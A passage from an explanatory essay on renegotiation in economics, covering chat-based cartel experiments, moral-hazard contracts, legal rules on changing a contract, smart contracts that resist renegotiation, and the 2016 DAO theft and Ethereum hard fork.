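Victims of cheating tended to forgive when they could talk. Among players who had kept to an agreement while their partner cheated, 65 per cent charged the high price in the second stage if they could talk first, compared with 45 per cent if they could not. From the 16th game on, the gap widened to 75 per cent against 39 per cent. After one player had cheated, someone proposed the high price in 89 per cent of the conversations, and 64 per cent of the pairs who heard this proposal carried it out.

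As a result, cheating became profitable. In the 15th and 16th games, players with a second chat who broke an agreement to charge the high price earned on average 35 units more than those who kept their agreement. People forgave cheating much as the theory predicts, but few exploited that forgiveness, and cooperation held steady.

The theory did better in the group that could chat only before the game. Cooperation there fell to 42 per cent in the 17th game and then recovered as more players threatened to charge the low price after any cheating. Cooper and Kühn estimate that receiving such a threat made a player 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Players who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, though they may have decided to be honest before they wrote it. Cheating lowered earnings by 28 units on average among players who had sent or received a threat, or had promised to be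 trustworthy, and raised them by 24 among everyone else in the group.

Explicit threats came up in 14 per cent of the opening conversations in that group but in fewer than 2 per cent when a second chat was coming. Perhaps the players with a second chat saw that they would not carry out a threat. They may also have had little need for one, since most of their partners were honest from the start.

### Anger, apologies and trust

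Cooper and Kühn think the second chat deterred cheating because it let victims tell the cheater off. About 73 per cent of victims did so. One of the milder messages was "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas", and victims often used language that the instructions had asked them to avoid.

If this explanation is right, the students had found a small compensating punishment. A rebuke hurts the cheater but not the victim, who may even enjoy writing it. It also doesn't prevent a deal, since the victim can insult the cheater and then agree to the high price. The standard theory leaves this out because its payoffs include only money.

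Some of the evidence fits. Vague threats, which warned of consequences without naming a price, made players with a second chat about 25 percentage points less likely to cheat. They had no significant effect on players who could not talk later, perhaps because there the sender would have no chance to write an angry message. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let players who used the fixed menu send another message between the stages, but only about what they intended to do next. With no way to scold anyone, the second message neither raised nor lowered cooperation. (Cooperation was already collapsing under the fixed menu, however, so renegotiation had little left to destroy.)

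Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Twenty of the 76 players with a second chat were rebuked at some point. They broke 49 per cent of their agreements overall and 52 per cent after their first rebuke, so being told off did not reform them. Cooper and Kühn therefore suggest that the other 56 players were the ones who feared a rebuke, and point out that they broke only 2 per cent of their agreements. But people are seldom told off unless they cheat, so a group of people who were never told off will have a low rate of cheating almost by definition. Cooper and Kühn call their account of these players' motives an educated guess, and admit that they have no direct evidence that the players disliked being scolded.

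Victims who scolded their partner were also more likely to punish them financially, so scolding did not simply replace financial punishment. Of those who scolded, 42 per cent charged less than the high price in the second stage, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not. Angry people may just be more inclined to punish in both ways.

Apologies are a poor explanation for the extra cooperation. Cheaters apologised in 48 per cent of the conversations that followed cheating and made excuses in 45 per cent. But an apology that helps a cheater win forgiveness makes cheating more attractive, as it does in the theory.

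A second conversation might also restore trust and so make the reward for honesty more certain, but there was almost no doubt to remove when nobody had cheated. Charging the high price in the second stage pays 120 if the partner does the same and only 4 otherwise. Yet 97 per cent of these players charged it without a second chat, compared with 100 per cent with one.

Promises are a slightly better explanation for the cooperation, because players in both chat groups who promised to be trustworthy were less likely to cheat. But receiving a promise did not significantly change how a player behaved, and in the group with a second chat, promises appeared in only 9 per cent of the opening conversations. Promises therefore cannot explain why cooperation was high from the first game with chat and stayed high.

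### What a fixed menu leaves out

The two studies' results may differ because their players could say different things. According to Cooper and Kühn, Andersson and Wengström's subjects also had a limited set of messages, so they could renegotiate but could not express their anger. On this reading, a second conversation weakens threats, as the theory predicts, but the chance to scold cheaters can more than offset that effect.

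A fixed menu also changes the threats people make. Cooper and Kühn's menu for both stages allowed players to threaten the low price, but 90 per cent of explicit threats named the medium price, which is too mild to deter cheating. Players who received an explicit threat cheated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest. In free chat, every explicit threat named the low price. People seem to think harder about a punishment when they have to write it themselves.

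Players using the menu could each send only one message, and both sent it at once, which may have made it harder to agree. In *Communication and Cooperation* (2016), Cooper and Kühn let players at Florida State University take turns and reply to each other. These players reached many more agreements but cooperated no more, because the share of messages proposing any punishment did not rise. Adding a third stage to the game, to make the link between cheating and its consequences easier to see, also had little effect on cooperation.

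### From students to firms and governments

The stakes were small. Cooper and Kühn paid a dollar for every 130 units, so a player who cheated an honest partner and was then forgiven gained 54 units, or about 42 cents. Average earnings per session were a little over $20. A student may well give up 42 cents to avoid a stranger's contempt, but a firm seems less likely to forgo a large profit for the same reason. The gain from cheating grows with the size of the market, while a rebuke presumably doesn't hurt any more. I therefore expect the standard prediction to do better when more money is involved, but neither experiment varied the stakes to test this.

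 Partners were also strangers who would probably never knowingly meet again, so a cheater had no reputation to lose. (One student tried to warn two later partners about a player who had cheated him, using an identification number that he only half remembered.)

Cooper and Kühn had doubts about applying the result to companies. Competition for jobs may select for people who don't mind being told off. Managers may see breaking a promise to a rival as acceptable, as poker players see bluffing. Their colleagues' approval may also matter more to them than a competitor's anger.

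Cooper and Kagel (2022), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, studied teams playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, they kept to the status quo 87 per cent of the time. A board or a cabinet might therefore be slower than one person both to start cheating and to call off a punishment.

Firms and governments also find it harder to talk than students at a keyboard do. In another experiment by Andersson and Wengström, also described in Wengström's *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* (2007), two sellers set prices repeatedly and could send messages that were free, cheap or expensive. When messages cost money, the sellers sent fewer of them, charged higher prices and kept to their agreements better. The economist Barbara McCutcheon had argued in 1997 that laws against price-fixing might help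 cartels in this way, since firms would risk one meeting to set a price but not another to forgive a cheater. Prices in the experiment moved in the direction she predicted, but Andersson found that the results did not support her explanation.

Real cartels can also choose threats that the experiments left out. Cooper and Kühn's students could not cost a cheater money without losing some themselves, but a real firm can sometimes profit from punishing. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from the European Commission's 1985 wood pulp case. According to the document, Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, would respect the Spanish firm ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere. If ENCE kept undercutting, Finncell would reconsider its policy on sales in Spain. Selling more pulp there might well have been profitable for Finncell, so it would then have had little reason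 to waive the punishment if ENCE asked.

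## An employer and a worker who both want to rewrite the contract

Both parties to an agreement can want to drop it even when neither has cheated. An employer may tie a worker's pay to results to encourage effort. Once the worker has made the effort, the scheme can no longer encourage it and only leaves the worker's pay to luck. Both can then gain by agreeing on a fixed wage before the results come in. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, studied what happens when the worker expects this change.

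### A worker paid by results

The employer in the model sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it, and a good result depends partly on luck. This is a case of moral hazard, the problem of inducing effort or care that the other party cannot observe. The employer cares only about average profit, while the worker dislikes risk.

The employer offers a contract. The worker accepts it and privately decides whether to make an effort. Before anyone knows the result, the employer may offer a new contract, which the worker can accept or refuse. Once the result is known, the employer pays what the contract in force requires. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz explain in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (2026) that allowing several rounds of offers makes no difference if the number of rounds is fixed, because all the real bargaining would happen in the last one.

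Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of their pay, so that each extra unit of money is worth less to them than the one before. A good result has a probability of 0.75 if the worker makes an effort and 0.25 if not. Effort costs the worker 10 units of utility, and they could get 10 by working elsewhere. Let a be the square root of the pay for a good result and b the square root of the pay for a bad one. The cheapest contract that gets the worker to sign and then to work satisfies

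0.75a + 0.25b − 10 = 10,

0.25a + 0.75b = 10.

The first equation makes taking the job and working hard just as good for the worker as the outside option, and the second makes shirking no better. The solution is a = 25 and b = 5, so the worker gets 625 for a good result and 25 for a bad one. If the worker works hard, the employer pays 475 on average.

Once the worker has made the effort, a flat wage of 400 would give them the same utility from pay, 20, without the risk, and would save the employer 75 on average. The two can share that saving. At a flat wage of 430, for instance, the worker is better off and the employer still saves 45.

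But a worker who expects the flat wage has no reason to work. Shirking and then collecting 400 gives them a utility of 20, compared with 10 for working.

| Pay | Worker's utility with effort | Worker's utility without effort | Average cost with effort | Average cost without effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 or 25 | 10 | 10 | 475 | 175 |
| Flat 400 | 10 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Flat 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

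### Why effort becomes random

The employer would offer 400 only if fairly sure that the worker had made an effort. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that a contract can therefore still produce some effort, as long as the employer remains unsure whether the worker made one.

In their solution, the worker makes an effort with a certain probability and then chooses between two pay schemes. A worker who has made an effort chooses the risky scheme, which pays either 625 or 25, while one who has not chooses a flat 100. Both options are worth 10 to the worker, who is therefore willing to decide at random whether to make an effort.

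The employer's doubt about whether the worker made the effort protects the risky scheme, because any offer meant for a hard worker may also attract a shirker. Suppose the employer makes the scheme slightly safer, so that it pays 622.50 after a good result and 26.52 after a bad one. A worker who made the effort is just as happy, and the employer saves 1.49 on average. But a shirker would now prefer this scheme to the flat 100, because it pays more than before after a bad result, which is what a shirker usually gets. The cheapest way to prevent that is to raise the flat wage to 102.01, which costs the employer an extra 2.01 whenever the worker has shirked.

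For very small changes, the employer's saving on a hard worker is three-quarters of the extra cost of a shirker. If x is the probability that the worker made an effort, the employer gains from the new offer only if 3x > 4(1 − x), or x > 4/7. The contract therefore survives as long as x is no more than 4/7, about 57 per cent. The employer wants effort as often as possible, so x settles at 4/7.

Suppose a good result is worth 1,000 to the employer and a bad one nothing. If neither side could reopen the contract, the employer would make 750 − 475 = 275 on average. With a worker who never makes an effort and earns a flat 100, the employer would make 250 − 100 = 150. The random solution gives the employer about 221, which is 54 less than if the contract couldn't be reopened. The employer bears that whole loss, since the worker gets 10 either way.

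The employer can reach the same outcome by offering only the risky scheme at first and proposing the flat 100 later. A shirker accepts the flat 100, which saves the employer 75, and a hard worker refuses it. In this version the parties actually renegotiate, in three cases out of seven, unlike the players in Ray's two-round game.

In their working paper of the same title, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) show that the worker doesn't have to decide at random whether to work. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the employer cannot tell them apart, those who mind it least will work and the rest will not. Each worker then makes a definite choice that looks random to the employer. When the worker can choose from a range of effort levels, the possible choices run from the minimum to more than the employer would have asked for under a binding contract.

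An employer can sometimes get more effort by overpaying. In the example, adding 5 units to the worker's utility in every case means paying 900 or 100 under the risky scheme and 225 under the flat one. The worker can then work two-thirds of the time without tempting the employer to make a new offer. This helps because workers with this kind of utility need less protection from risk when they are better paid. But it is expensive, so overpaying at all is worthwhile here only if a good result is worth at least about 3,317 more than a bad one.

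### Who makes the offer

The result depends on the employer making the offer. Wickelgren (2003) reports in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) found that the original contract survives if the worker proposes the change. Intuitively, if only shirkers are likely to request a flat 400, the employer should refuse, because the existing contract costs just 175 on average when the worker has made no effort.

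However, an employer who thinks hard workers normally make this request would accept it. Fudenberg and Tirole maintained that their conclusion also holds when the worker proposes, but they had to add a stricter requirement that the contract survive any reasonable interpretation the employer might make of a proposal. So the dispute is partly about whether asking for safer pay looks like an admission of idleness.

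Fudenberg and Tirole's model implies that managers who have made long-term decisions should be able to choose between safe and risky pay, and that some managers' pay will not depend on how the firm does after they retire. Fudenberg and Tirole saw some resemblance to actual executive pay. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans, which let managers choose when to cash in. Only 14 had plans that gave managers stock with restrictions on selling it. Fudenberg and Tirole described the match as a casual impression, and it is weak evidence, since tax rules or competition for managers could produce the same pattern.

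All these results concern contracts in which the only message is the worker's choice of scheme. Attar and colleagues have designed a contract that would restore full effort and that the parties could write in software.

### Secrets that prevent a deal

Because the worker chooses effort at random, the employer doesn't know how hard the worker tried, which makes a new deal expensive. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) describes a case where the private information exists from the start and the difficulty is keeping it private.

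A firm buys insurance against bad times, but the insurer can see only how many people the firm employs, not how profitable it is. If the firm could collect just by reporting bad times, it would always report them. The contract therefore pays out only if the firm employs fewer people than it would like in each of two periods. A prosperous firm would lose too much by cutting its workforce, so only a struggling firm claims.

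The insurer learns from low employment in the first period that times really are bad. After that, holding employment down wastes money, and both sides would gain by letting the firm hire again and sharing the benefit. But if a prosperous firm expects this, it only has to pretend to struggle for one period instead of two. This makes the insurance harder to provide, even though both the insurer and the firm want the change.

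Dewatripont and Maskin discuss several ways around the problem. A prosperous firm might sometimes choose low employment in the first period, so that the insurer can never be certain of the firm's condition. If the firm cannot adjust its workforce between periods, there is nothing to renegotiate. The firm and the insurer might even agree not to install a system for monitoring first-period employment, because an insurer who learns less has less reason to propose a change. The drawback is that the firm will then choose whatever first-period employment suits it.

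Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, apply a similar idea to sales. A head office sets a price schedule for its shops. When a customer places a small order, the salesperson may want to offer a discount on a larger one. Customers who want a lot sometimes begin with a small order, so the salesperson never knows exactly how much a customer wants. Evans and Reiche prove that for a large class of schedules, the salesperson can do no better than offer the original schedule again. The customer then buys what they would have bought if discounts had been impossible.

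### A contract meant to frighten a rival

Firms sometimes sign contracts mainly to influence someone outside them. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) describes an established firm that uses an agreement with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. The firm promises high severance pay, which makes cutting jobs expensive. A potential competitor therefore expects the firm to keep producing heavily after a newcomer enters, which would leave the newcomer little profit, so it stays away.

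Suppose that after a competitor enters, dismissing a worker would save the firm 30 and cost the worker 10. If the contract sets severance pay at 60, the firm will keep the worker. But if the two agree to lower severance pay to 20, the firm can dismiss the worker and each will be 10 better off. The firm then cuts its output as it would have without the contract. A competitor who understands this will enter anyway. Dewatripont concluded that when everyone has the same information, such a contract is useless for deterring entry.

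Private information can make the commitment hold. Suppose that only the firm knows whether dismissing the worker would save it 30 or 80, and the worker thinks these equally likely. A firm that would save 80 will pay the full 60 if it has to, but if the worker agrees to a lower rate, every firm will claim that it would save only 30. A firm that would save 30 will pay at most 30, so accepting that amount gives the worker a certain gain of 20. Insisting on 60 gives the worker an even chance of gaining 50, worth 25 on average. The worker therefore insists, and a firm that would save only 30 doesn't dismiss them, even though both could gain from a dismissal at a lower rate. More complicated offers could recover some of this lost gain, but not all of it.

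Dewatripont pointed out that private information usually makes contracting parties worse off when they want to share risk. Here it helps them because it makes their threat believable. If the threat keeps the competitor away, their customers may well pay higher prices.

The firm can reveal its secret by acting on it, as in the insurance example. Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin later showed that the contract loses its deterrent effect if the parties can keep renegotiating during production.

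### What the courts say

An employer and a worker could try to prevent renegotiation with a clause that forbids any change to the contract, but American courts have generally refused to enforce such clauses. In the leading case, *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), an employment contract ruled out oral changes, but the employer later agreed orally to let the employee make an investment. New York's highest court held that the clause did not cancel that consent.

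Judge Benjamin Cardozo's reasoning went well beyond oral changes. He wrote, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." He argued that when two people make a new agreement that contradicts an old one, the new one ends the old one, including any promise never to make a new one. This is close to Hobbes's argument that whoever can bind can also release, though Hobbes was writing about a sovereign and Cardozo about two contracting parties.

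Davis (2006) explains in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* that lawmakers have since modified the rule without abandoning it. Nearly every American state has adopted a provision letting parties to a sale of goods require any changes to their contract to be in writing. But the parties can still undo the contract in writing whenever they both want to. Davis found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract.

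Courts do reject some changes, mostly where one side had little choice but to agree. In 1809, an English court refused to enforce a promise of higher pay to sailors in mid-voyage, because they had given nothing new in return. That rule would not obviously stop the employer and worker in the example, because each gives something in return. The worker gives up the chance of 625, and the employer gives up the chance of paying only 25.

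### The case for letting people bind themselves together

Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the law should help people make commitments that they cannot later agree to undo. Lawyers had usually thought of a contract as a way for each party to bind itself to the other. Jolls pointed out that two parties may also want to bind themselves against a change that both will later favour. According to Davis, she thought this need could arise in almost any relationship where someone who dislikes risk works first and learns the result later, such as sharecropping or the employment of managers.

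A ban on renegotiation could also be enforced if courts were willing, because either the employer or the worker would always have a reason to ask a court to restore the original terms. They agree on the flat 400 only while neither knows the result. If the result is good, the worker will want the original contract back because it paid 625. If it is bad, the employer will want it back because it paid only 25. If both expect the court to restore it, the flat wage would not protect the worker from risk, and they have no reason to agree to it.

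Davis describes other situations in which a ban could help. A software developer promises a retailer a website for $100,000, in time for a product launch in October. In August, the developer threatens to stop work unless the price rises to $150,000. It may be too late to find another developer, so the retailer agrees. Developers who can count on this have a reason to bid low and raise the price later, which makes it harder for retailers to tell which developers are really cheap. A contract that the parties could not amend would discourage such bids.

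A ban could also protect investment in qualities that a court cannot judge, such as the look of the website. The contract might let the developer name a single price, which the retailer must pay or walk away from. A developer who had made an excellent site could then charge for it. Without a ban, though, if the retailer refuses to pay $100,000, both would rather bargain than waste the site, and a developer with no other buyer may end up with $25,000. A developer who foresees this will invest less in the site.

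### The case for flexibility

A ban that prevents harmful changes can also prevent useful ones. If the retailer pays the developer by the number of visitors to the site and a severe recession keeps shoppers away, both might want to switch to a fixed fee for a reason unrelated to the developer's effort. They could allow an exception for an "unusually severe" recession, but Davis doubts that they could define that in advance.

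This is a serious drawback if changes are common. Choi and Triantis write in *Designing Contract Modification* that modification is normal in long-term commercial contracts. Parties often change terms because they have learned something new, but also because one of them has gained bargaining power. Choi and Triantis argue that even the second kind of change can be useful. A company that expects to have better alternatives in a few years may refuse to sign now if it can never ask for better terms. If it can ask later, it can sign early, and both sides can then share risks and invest in the relationship.

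Weaker parties may also agree to bans on renegotiation that do them no good. Davis imagines a landlord who expects labour to be scarce at harvest time, when a sharecropper could demand better terms. The landlord has a reason to slip a ban into the contract even if it makes the two of them worse off overall, and the sharecropper may not understand what the ban means.

The parties to contracts like Dewatripont's want to make them permanent to keep competitors out. Davis thinks antitrust law should deal with these contracts case by case, and does not think they justify a blanket refusal to enforce bans on renegotiation.

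He nevertheless rejects Jolls's conclusion. He accepts that a ban could sometimes help both parties, but he sees little sign that many people want one. He thinks those who do can get much the same effect by giving a third party a claim on them.

### Owing money to someone else

The simplest version is a promise to pay a third party a large sum if the contract changes. The employer and worker might agree to owe a neighbour 1,000, far more than the 75 they could gain from the flat wage. But they can pay the neighbour to give up the claim, as the seller could with the third party in Schelling's house sale. The neighbour gets nothing if the contract stands, so should accept 10, which leaves the pair 65 to share.

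Like Schelling, Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for third parties known to be incorruptible. Without such a third party, the employer and worker can try to make the claim harder to buy back. Boukouras (2014), in *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, considers issuing many claims, each of which entitles its holder to compensation if the contract changes. This fails too if the employer and worker know how many claims exist. They can offer a tiny price for each claim and promise to buy them and change the contract only if every holder sells. A holder who refuses blocks the change and is left with a worthless claim, so everyone sells.

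The method works in his model if the parties don't know how many claims are in circulation or who holds them. They might print a large pile, destroy a handful without counting and give the rest away in a marketplace. They could then never be sure they had bought back every claim, and a single missing one would make the change too expensive. Boukouras also argues that a secret change would fail if court hearings are public, because neither party could sue the other for breaking the secret deal without alerting the people who hold the claims.

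Davis is more confident that numbers alone would be enough, because he expects some members of a large group to hold out for a better offer if every member must consent. In Boukouras's account, the holders sell because they believe the first offer is final. Who is right depends on whether the parties can convince a large group that they will not raise their offer later.

Under Davis's own proposal, whoever gains from a change to the contract must hand over the gain to a trustee, who holds it in trust for a large group, such as all the members of a local business association. The trustee cannot waive the payment. The arrangement is cheap to set up because nobody needs to contact the members when the parties sign. The party who loses from the change gets a share of the money for reporting it, and cannot sign that share away.

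The trust removes the appeal of the flat 400 for both the employer and the worker, because each would bear any loss from the change but have to give up any gain. If the result is bad, the worker has received 375 more than the original contract allowed and must give it up. The employer, who would have paid only 25 under that contract, has a reason to inform the trustee. If the result is good, the employer has saved 225 and must hand it over, so the worker has a reason to inform the trustee.

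Davis argues that this is compatible with Cardozo's opinion, because the parties give other people a say in changing the contract rather than destroying their own power to change it. Courts already protect the rights of third parties in this way. Some sports leagues restrict renegotiation without using a trust. The National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement with its players' union barred individual teams and players from renegotiating between March 1 and June 30. Other limits in that agreement may exist mainly to protect the league's salary caps, but Davis finds the March-to-June ban hard to explain unless it was meant to preserve incentives near the end of the season.

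He knew of nobody who had used his trust to prevent a contract from changing, even though Canadian lawyers routinely used similar trusts in financial deals. He took this as a sign that few people want unchangeable contracts, but admitted the evidence was far from conclusive. Lawyers may not have thought of it, or may have feared that a court would see it as a disguised ban.

The trust also covers only legally binding changes. If one party breaks the contract and the other chooses not to sue, the trustee can do nothing. The employer and worker could therefore leave the contract as it is and informally agree on 400. But the employer would be tempted to pay 25 if the result was bad, and the worker would be tempted to demand 625 if it was good.

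## Contracts written in software that the parties cannot amend

Courts will not enforce a ban on changing a contract, but a computer program might. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for instance by paying a supplier when goods arrive. These programs usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common and that nobody can alter without enormous computing power. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, argue that people can use smart contracts to bind themselves to penalties that they cannot renegotiate and courts cannot reverse. (Both were consultants to a blockchain startup when they wrote the paper.)

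Their main concern is one party pressuring the other for better terms, as when the website developer threatens to stop work unless the price rises. A penalty for demanding more might deter this, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the harm done, and the parties tend to bargain them away. A program that the parties cannot amend would collect the penalty automatically.

Automatic payment helps less when both parties want the change. Suppose the employer and worker from the previous section write their contract in software that pays 625 after a good result and 25 after a bad one. Once the worker has made the effort, they can sign a second agreement on paper. If the program pays 625, the worker hands back 225, and if it pays 25, the employer adds 375. The worker gets 400 either way, and the program is unchanged. A penalty in the program would not stop them, because the program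 can react only to what is on the ledger.

The parties can also empty the accounts from which the program pays, as Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) point out in *Mediated Renegotiation*. The parties could prevent this by depositing enough at the start to cover every possible payment, but then they could not use that money until the contract ended.

### A coin toss that punishes the offer

In their 2026 paper, Attar and colleagues leave the parties free to renegotiate but make it unprofitable for the employer to try. Their numerical example has the same odds and worker as the example in the previous section, except that effort lowers the worker's utility by 2 units instead of 10. The best contract then pays 169 for a good result and 81 for a bad one, which costs the employer 147 on average. Once the worker has made the effort, a flat payment of 144 would suit the worker just as well and save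 the employer 3 on average.

Their contract lets the worker privately report whether the employer has made a new offer. If the worker reports one, the program tosses a coin, shows the result only to the worker, and changes the worker's pay accordingly. The worker then decides whether to accept the offer. The last two columns assume that the worker has made the effort.

| Worker's report | Coin | Pay after good result | Pay after bad result | Worker's utility | Employer's average cost |
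|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | Either | 169 | 81 | 10 | 147 |
| Offer | Tails | 225 | 121 | 12 | 199 |
| Offer | Heads | 121 | 49 | 8 | 103 |

Suppose the employer offers the flat 144, which is worth 10 to the worker, and the worker reports the offer. After heads, the existing contract is worth 8 to the worker, who therefore accepts the offer. After tails, the existing contract is worth 12, so the worker refuses and the employer pays 199 on average. The employer's average cost is therefore 171.50, compared with 147 if it makes no offer.

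A lower offer wouldn't help the employer. The lowest flat wage that the worker would accept after heads is just over 100, and with that offer the employer would still pay about 149.50 on average. To be sure of acceptance, the employer would have to offer more than 196. So the employer does best to make no offer, and the worker, who expects none, has no reason to shirk.

Reporting is also in the worker's interest, because it turns an offer worth 10 into an even chance of 10 or 12. A worker who falsely reports an offer gets 8 or 12, which averages 10, the same as staying quiet. At these figures, the worker is also indifferent between working and shirking, but Attar and colleagues show that a tiny adjustment to the pay makes the worker strictly prefer working to shirking and staying quiet to making a false report.

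The worker has to see how the coin landed before answering the employer's offer. If neither side could see it, the worker would value the random contract at 10 and have no reason to refuse a slightly better offer. In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, some workers have to shirk so that the employer is unsure whether a worker made the effort. Here every worker can make the effort, because the employer's doubt comes from the coin, which matters only if the employer makes an offer.

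The threat can require very large payments. In the previous section's example, where effort lowers the worker's utility by 10, a fair coin would not work because the losing contract would have to give the worker negative utility from pay. A coin that favours the worker one time in five would work. The winning contract could pay 2,025 or 625, and the losing one 400 or nothing. The employer's best offer would then cost 515 on average instead of 475. But to guarantee the winning payment in advance, the employer would have to lock up 2,025 for a worker who will earn 475 on average.

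### Keeping the worker's report secret

The coin deters the employer only if the employer cannot see what the worker reported. Otherwise the employer could offer good terms to a worker who reported nothing and terrible terms to one who reported something. The worker would then report nothing and accept the good terms.

But a court must be able to find out later which row of the table applies, so the contract reveals the worker's report and the coin toss when it pays out. If the worker accepts a new offer, the old contract never pays out, and the report and the coin toss stay hidden.

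Everything sent to a program on a public blockchain is normally visible to everyone. Attar and colleagues keep the worker's report secret at first with a standard technique called commit-and-reveal. The worker runs the report and a secret random number through a hash function and publishes the resulting string of characters, from which nobody can work out the report. Later the worker discloses the report and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. The worker cannot change the report in the meantime, because finding a different one that produces the same string is practically impossible.

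Existing smart contracts cannot send the worker the result of a coin toss privately, so Attar and colleagues make the toss public and hide which side wins. A worker who reports an offer also chooses heads or tails as the winning side in the same hidden message, so the employer sees how the coin lands but doesn't know whether the worker has won.

This hides the report only for as long as the worker wants it hidden. The worker can give the employer the report and the secret number at any time, and the employer can check them against the published string. Suppose the employer offers a flat 146 to any worker who proves that they reported no offer. A worker who does so gets slightly more than 10, while one who triggers the coin toss gets 10 on average. The worker will take the 146, and the employer saves 1. Attar and colleagues assume that a new offer cannot depend on the worker's messages, but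 ordinary commit-and-reveal does not guarantee that. (Secret ballots face a similar problem, since voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes.)

The paper includes a working program for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, but Attar and colleagues describe the program as a bare demonstration. It decides the coin toss by whether a timestamp is odd or even, and it does not require the employer to deposit the money. It also relies on the employer to report the result of the work, and only the fear of a court keeps the employer honest. The program tosses the coin too late, when the employer reports the result. In the model, the worker must see the outcome of the toss while deciding whether to accept the offer.

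### Offers that sit alongside the contract

The model also assumes that a new contract replaces the old one, but the second agreement described at the start of this section leaves the program running and settles the difference afterwards. Attar and colleagues acknowledge that such an offer defeats their basic design. The employer could promise a flat 145 by adding 64 if the program pays 81, taking back 24 if it pays 169, and adjusting nothing otherwise. A worker who reported the offer would lose the deal, so the worker reports nothing and accepts.

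Attar and colleagues propose a contract that pays the same amount after every bad result, whatever the worker reported. When the result is bad, the employer therefore cannot tell from the payment whether the worker kept quiet. They claim this restores full effort for workers with a common type of utility function, but they omit the formal analysis from the paper. The claim matters because a side agreement is the obvious way around a program that nobody can change.

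The 2025 version did not cover side agreements. It also relied on duress law, which protects people's right to seek advice before signing, to ensure that the worker could consult the program before answering an offer. In the newer version, the original contract gives the worker this right, and the employer cannot remove it without the worker's consent. A take-it-or-leave-it offer that expires at once would therefore not help the employer, at least if the worker can reach the program in time.

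The newer version extends the result to negotiations that could go on forever, where the coin toss leads to one of two flat wages, leaving nothing to renegotiate. The earlier version also claimed that the method would work for a buyer dealing with a supplier whose costs are secret, but the newer one leaves a full analysis of such cases for later.

### A seller who can switch the program off

*Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) also uses hidden information to create commitment, but in its model one party can scrap the contract alone. A seller has a single durable good, and only the buyer knows how much they value it. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that such a seller has little power over the price. If the buyer refuses a high price, the seller will be tempted to lower it, so the buyer waits. When the seller can change the price often enough,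 it falls almost immediately to the least the buyer might be willing to pay.

Suppose the good is worth 3 to the buyer with 95 per cent probability and 1 otherwise. A seller who could commit to a price of 3 would earn 2.85 on average, while one who could not would earn little more than 1 by posting prices.

In a 2021 working version, Brzustowski and colleagues construct a contract that does better. The buyer privately reports a value to the program. If the report is 3, the program sells the good at once with about 97 per cent probability, at a price of about 1.77. In every later period it sells with a small, fixed probability at a price equal to the reported value. The seller learns only whether a sale has taken place. This contract earns the seller 1.71 on average, however often the seller can replace it.

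The seller may scrap the program at any time, but would then lose the buyer's report. A buyer who has not bought by the second period is fairly likely to value the good at 1. The seller's best new contract would sell at a price of 1, which is worth slightly less to the seller than keeping the old contract. Both sides would be at least as well off if the program sold faster, but the seller would have to lower the price to get the buyer to reveal their value again.

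This contract also withstands one kind of side agreement. The seller could leave the program running and offer the good for 1 whenever the program fails to sell it. Brzustowski and colleagues set the probability of a later sale so that the seller gains nothing from this.

### The theft from the DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. People bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and could then vote on which projects to fund. The DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description of it in words. In 2016, the program lost a large amount of money while running exactly as written, and Ethereum's users had to decide what to do about it.

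The DAO's code sent out a withdrawal before reducing the person's balance, so an attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. On 17 June, before the DAO had funded any projects, someone used this flaw to take about a third of what investors had paid in, according to LexBlog. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* puts the amount at about 3.6 million ether, and O'Hara (2017), in *Smart Contracts*, values it at $55 million. The thief could not spend the ether yet, because the DAO's rules held withdrawn money in a separate "child" fund for several weeks.

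Fortune (2016) noted that no bank or administrator could return the money. A group of programmers called Robin Hood therefore used the same flaw to move the rest, about 8.1 million ether, out of the thief's reach. They could also have tried to recover the stolen ether by attacking the thief's child fund. But the thief could do the same to them, and according to BitMEX, the two sides might have chased each other through new child funds indefinitely.

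That left the wider network to act. On 24 June, in *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked users for their views on a "soft fork", a change of rules that would block the thief's transactions. He reported that some people doubted there was anything to fix, because the thief had only done what the code allowed and investors had agreed to the code. Others wanted a "hard fork", which would change the ledger to move the ether out of the thief's control.

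The Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development, could not order this. Wilcke (2016) wrote on its behalf in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body could make the decision. Holders of ether voted online, and Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87 per cent of the votes supported the hard fork.

The change took effect on 20 July. About 12 million ether, including what Robin Hood had rescued, moved to a new program that only paid refunds to investors, at one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), about 85 per cent of miners, whose computers add transactions to the ledger, were by then working on the new version. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation's resources to that version.

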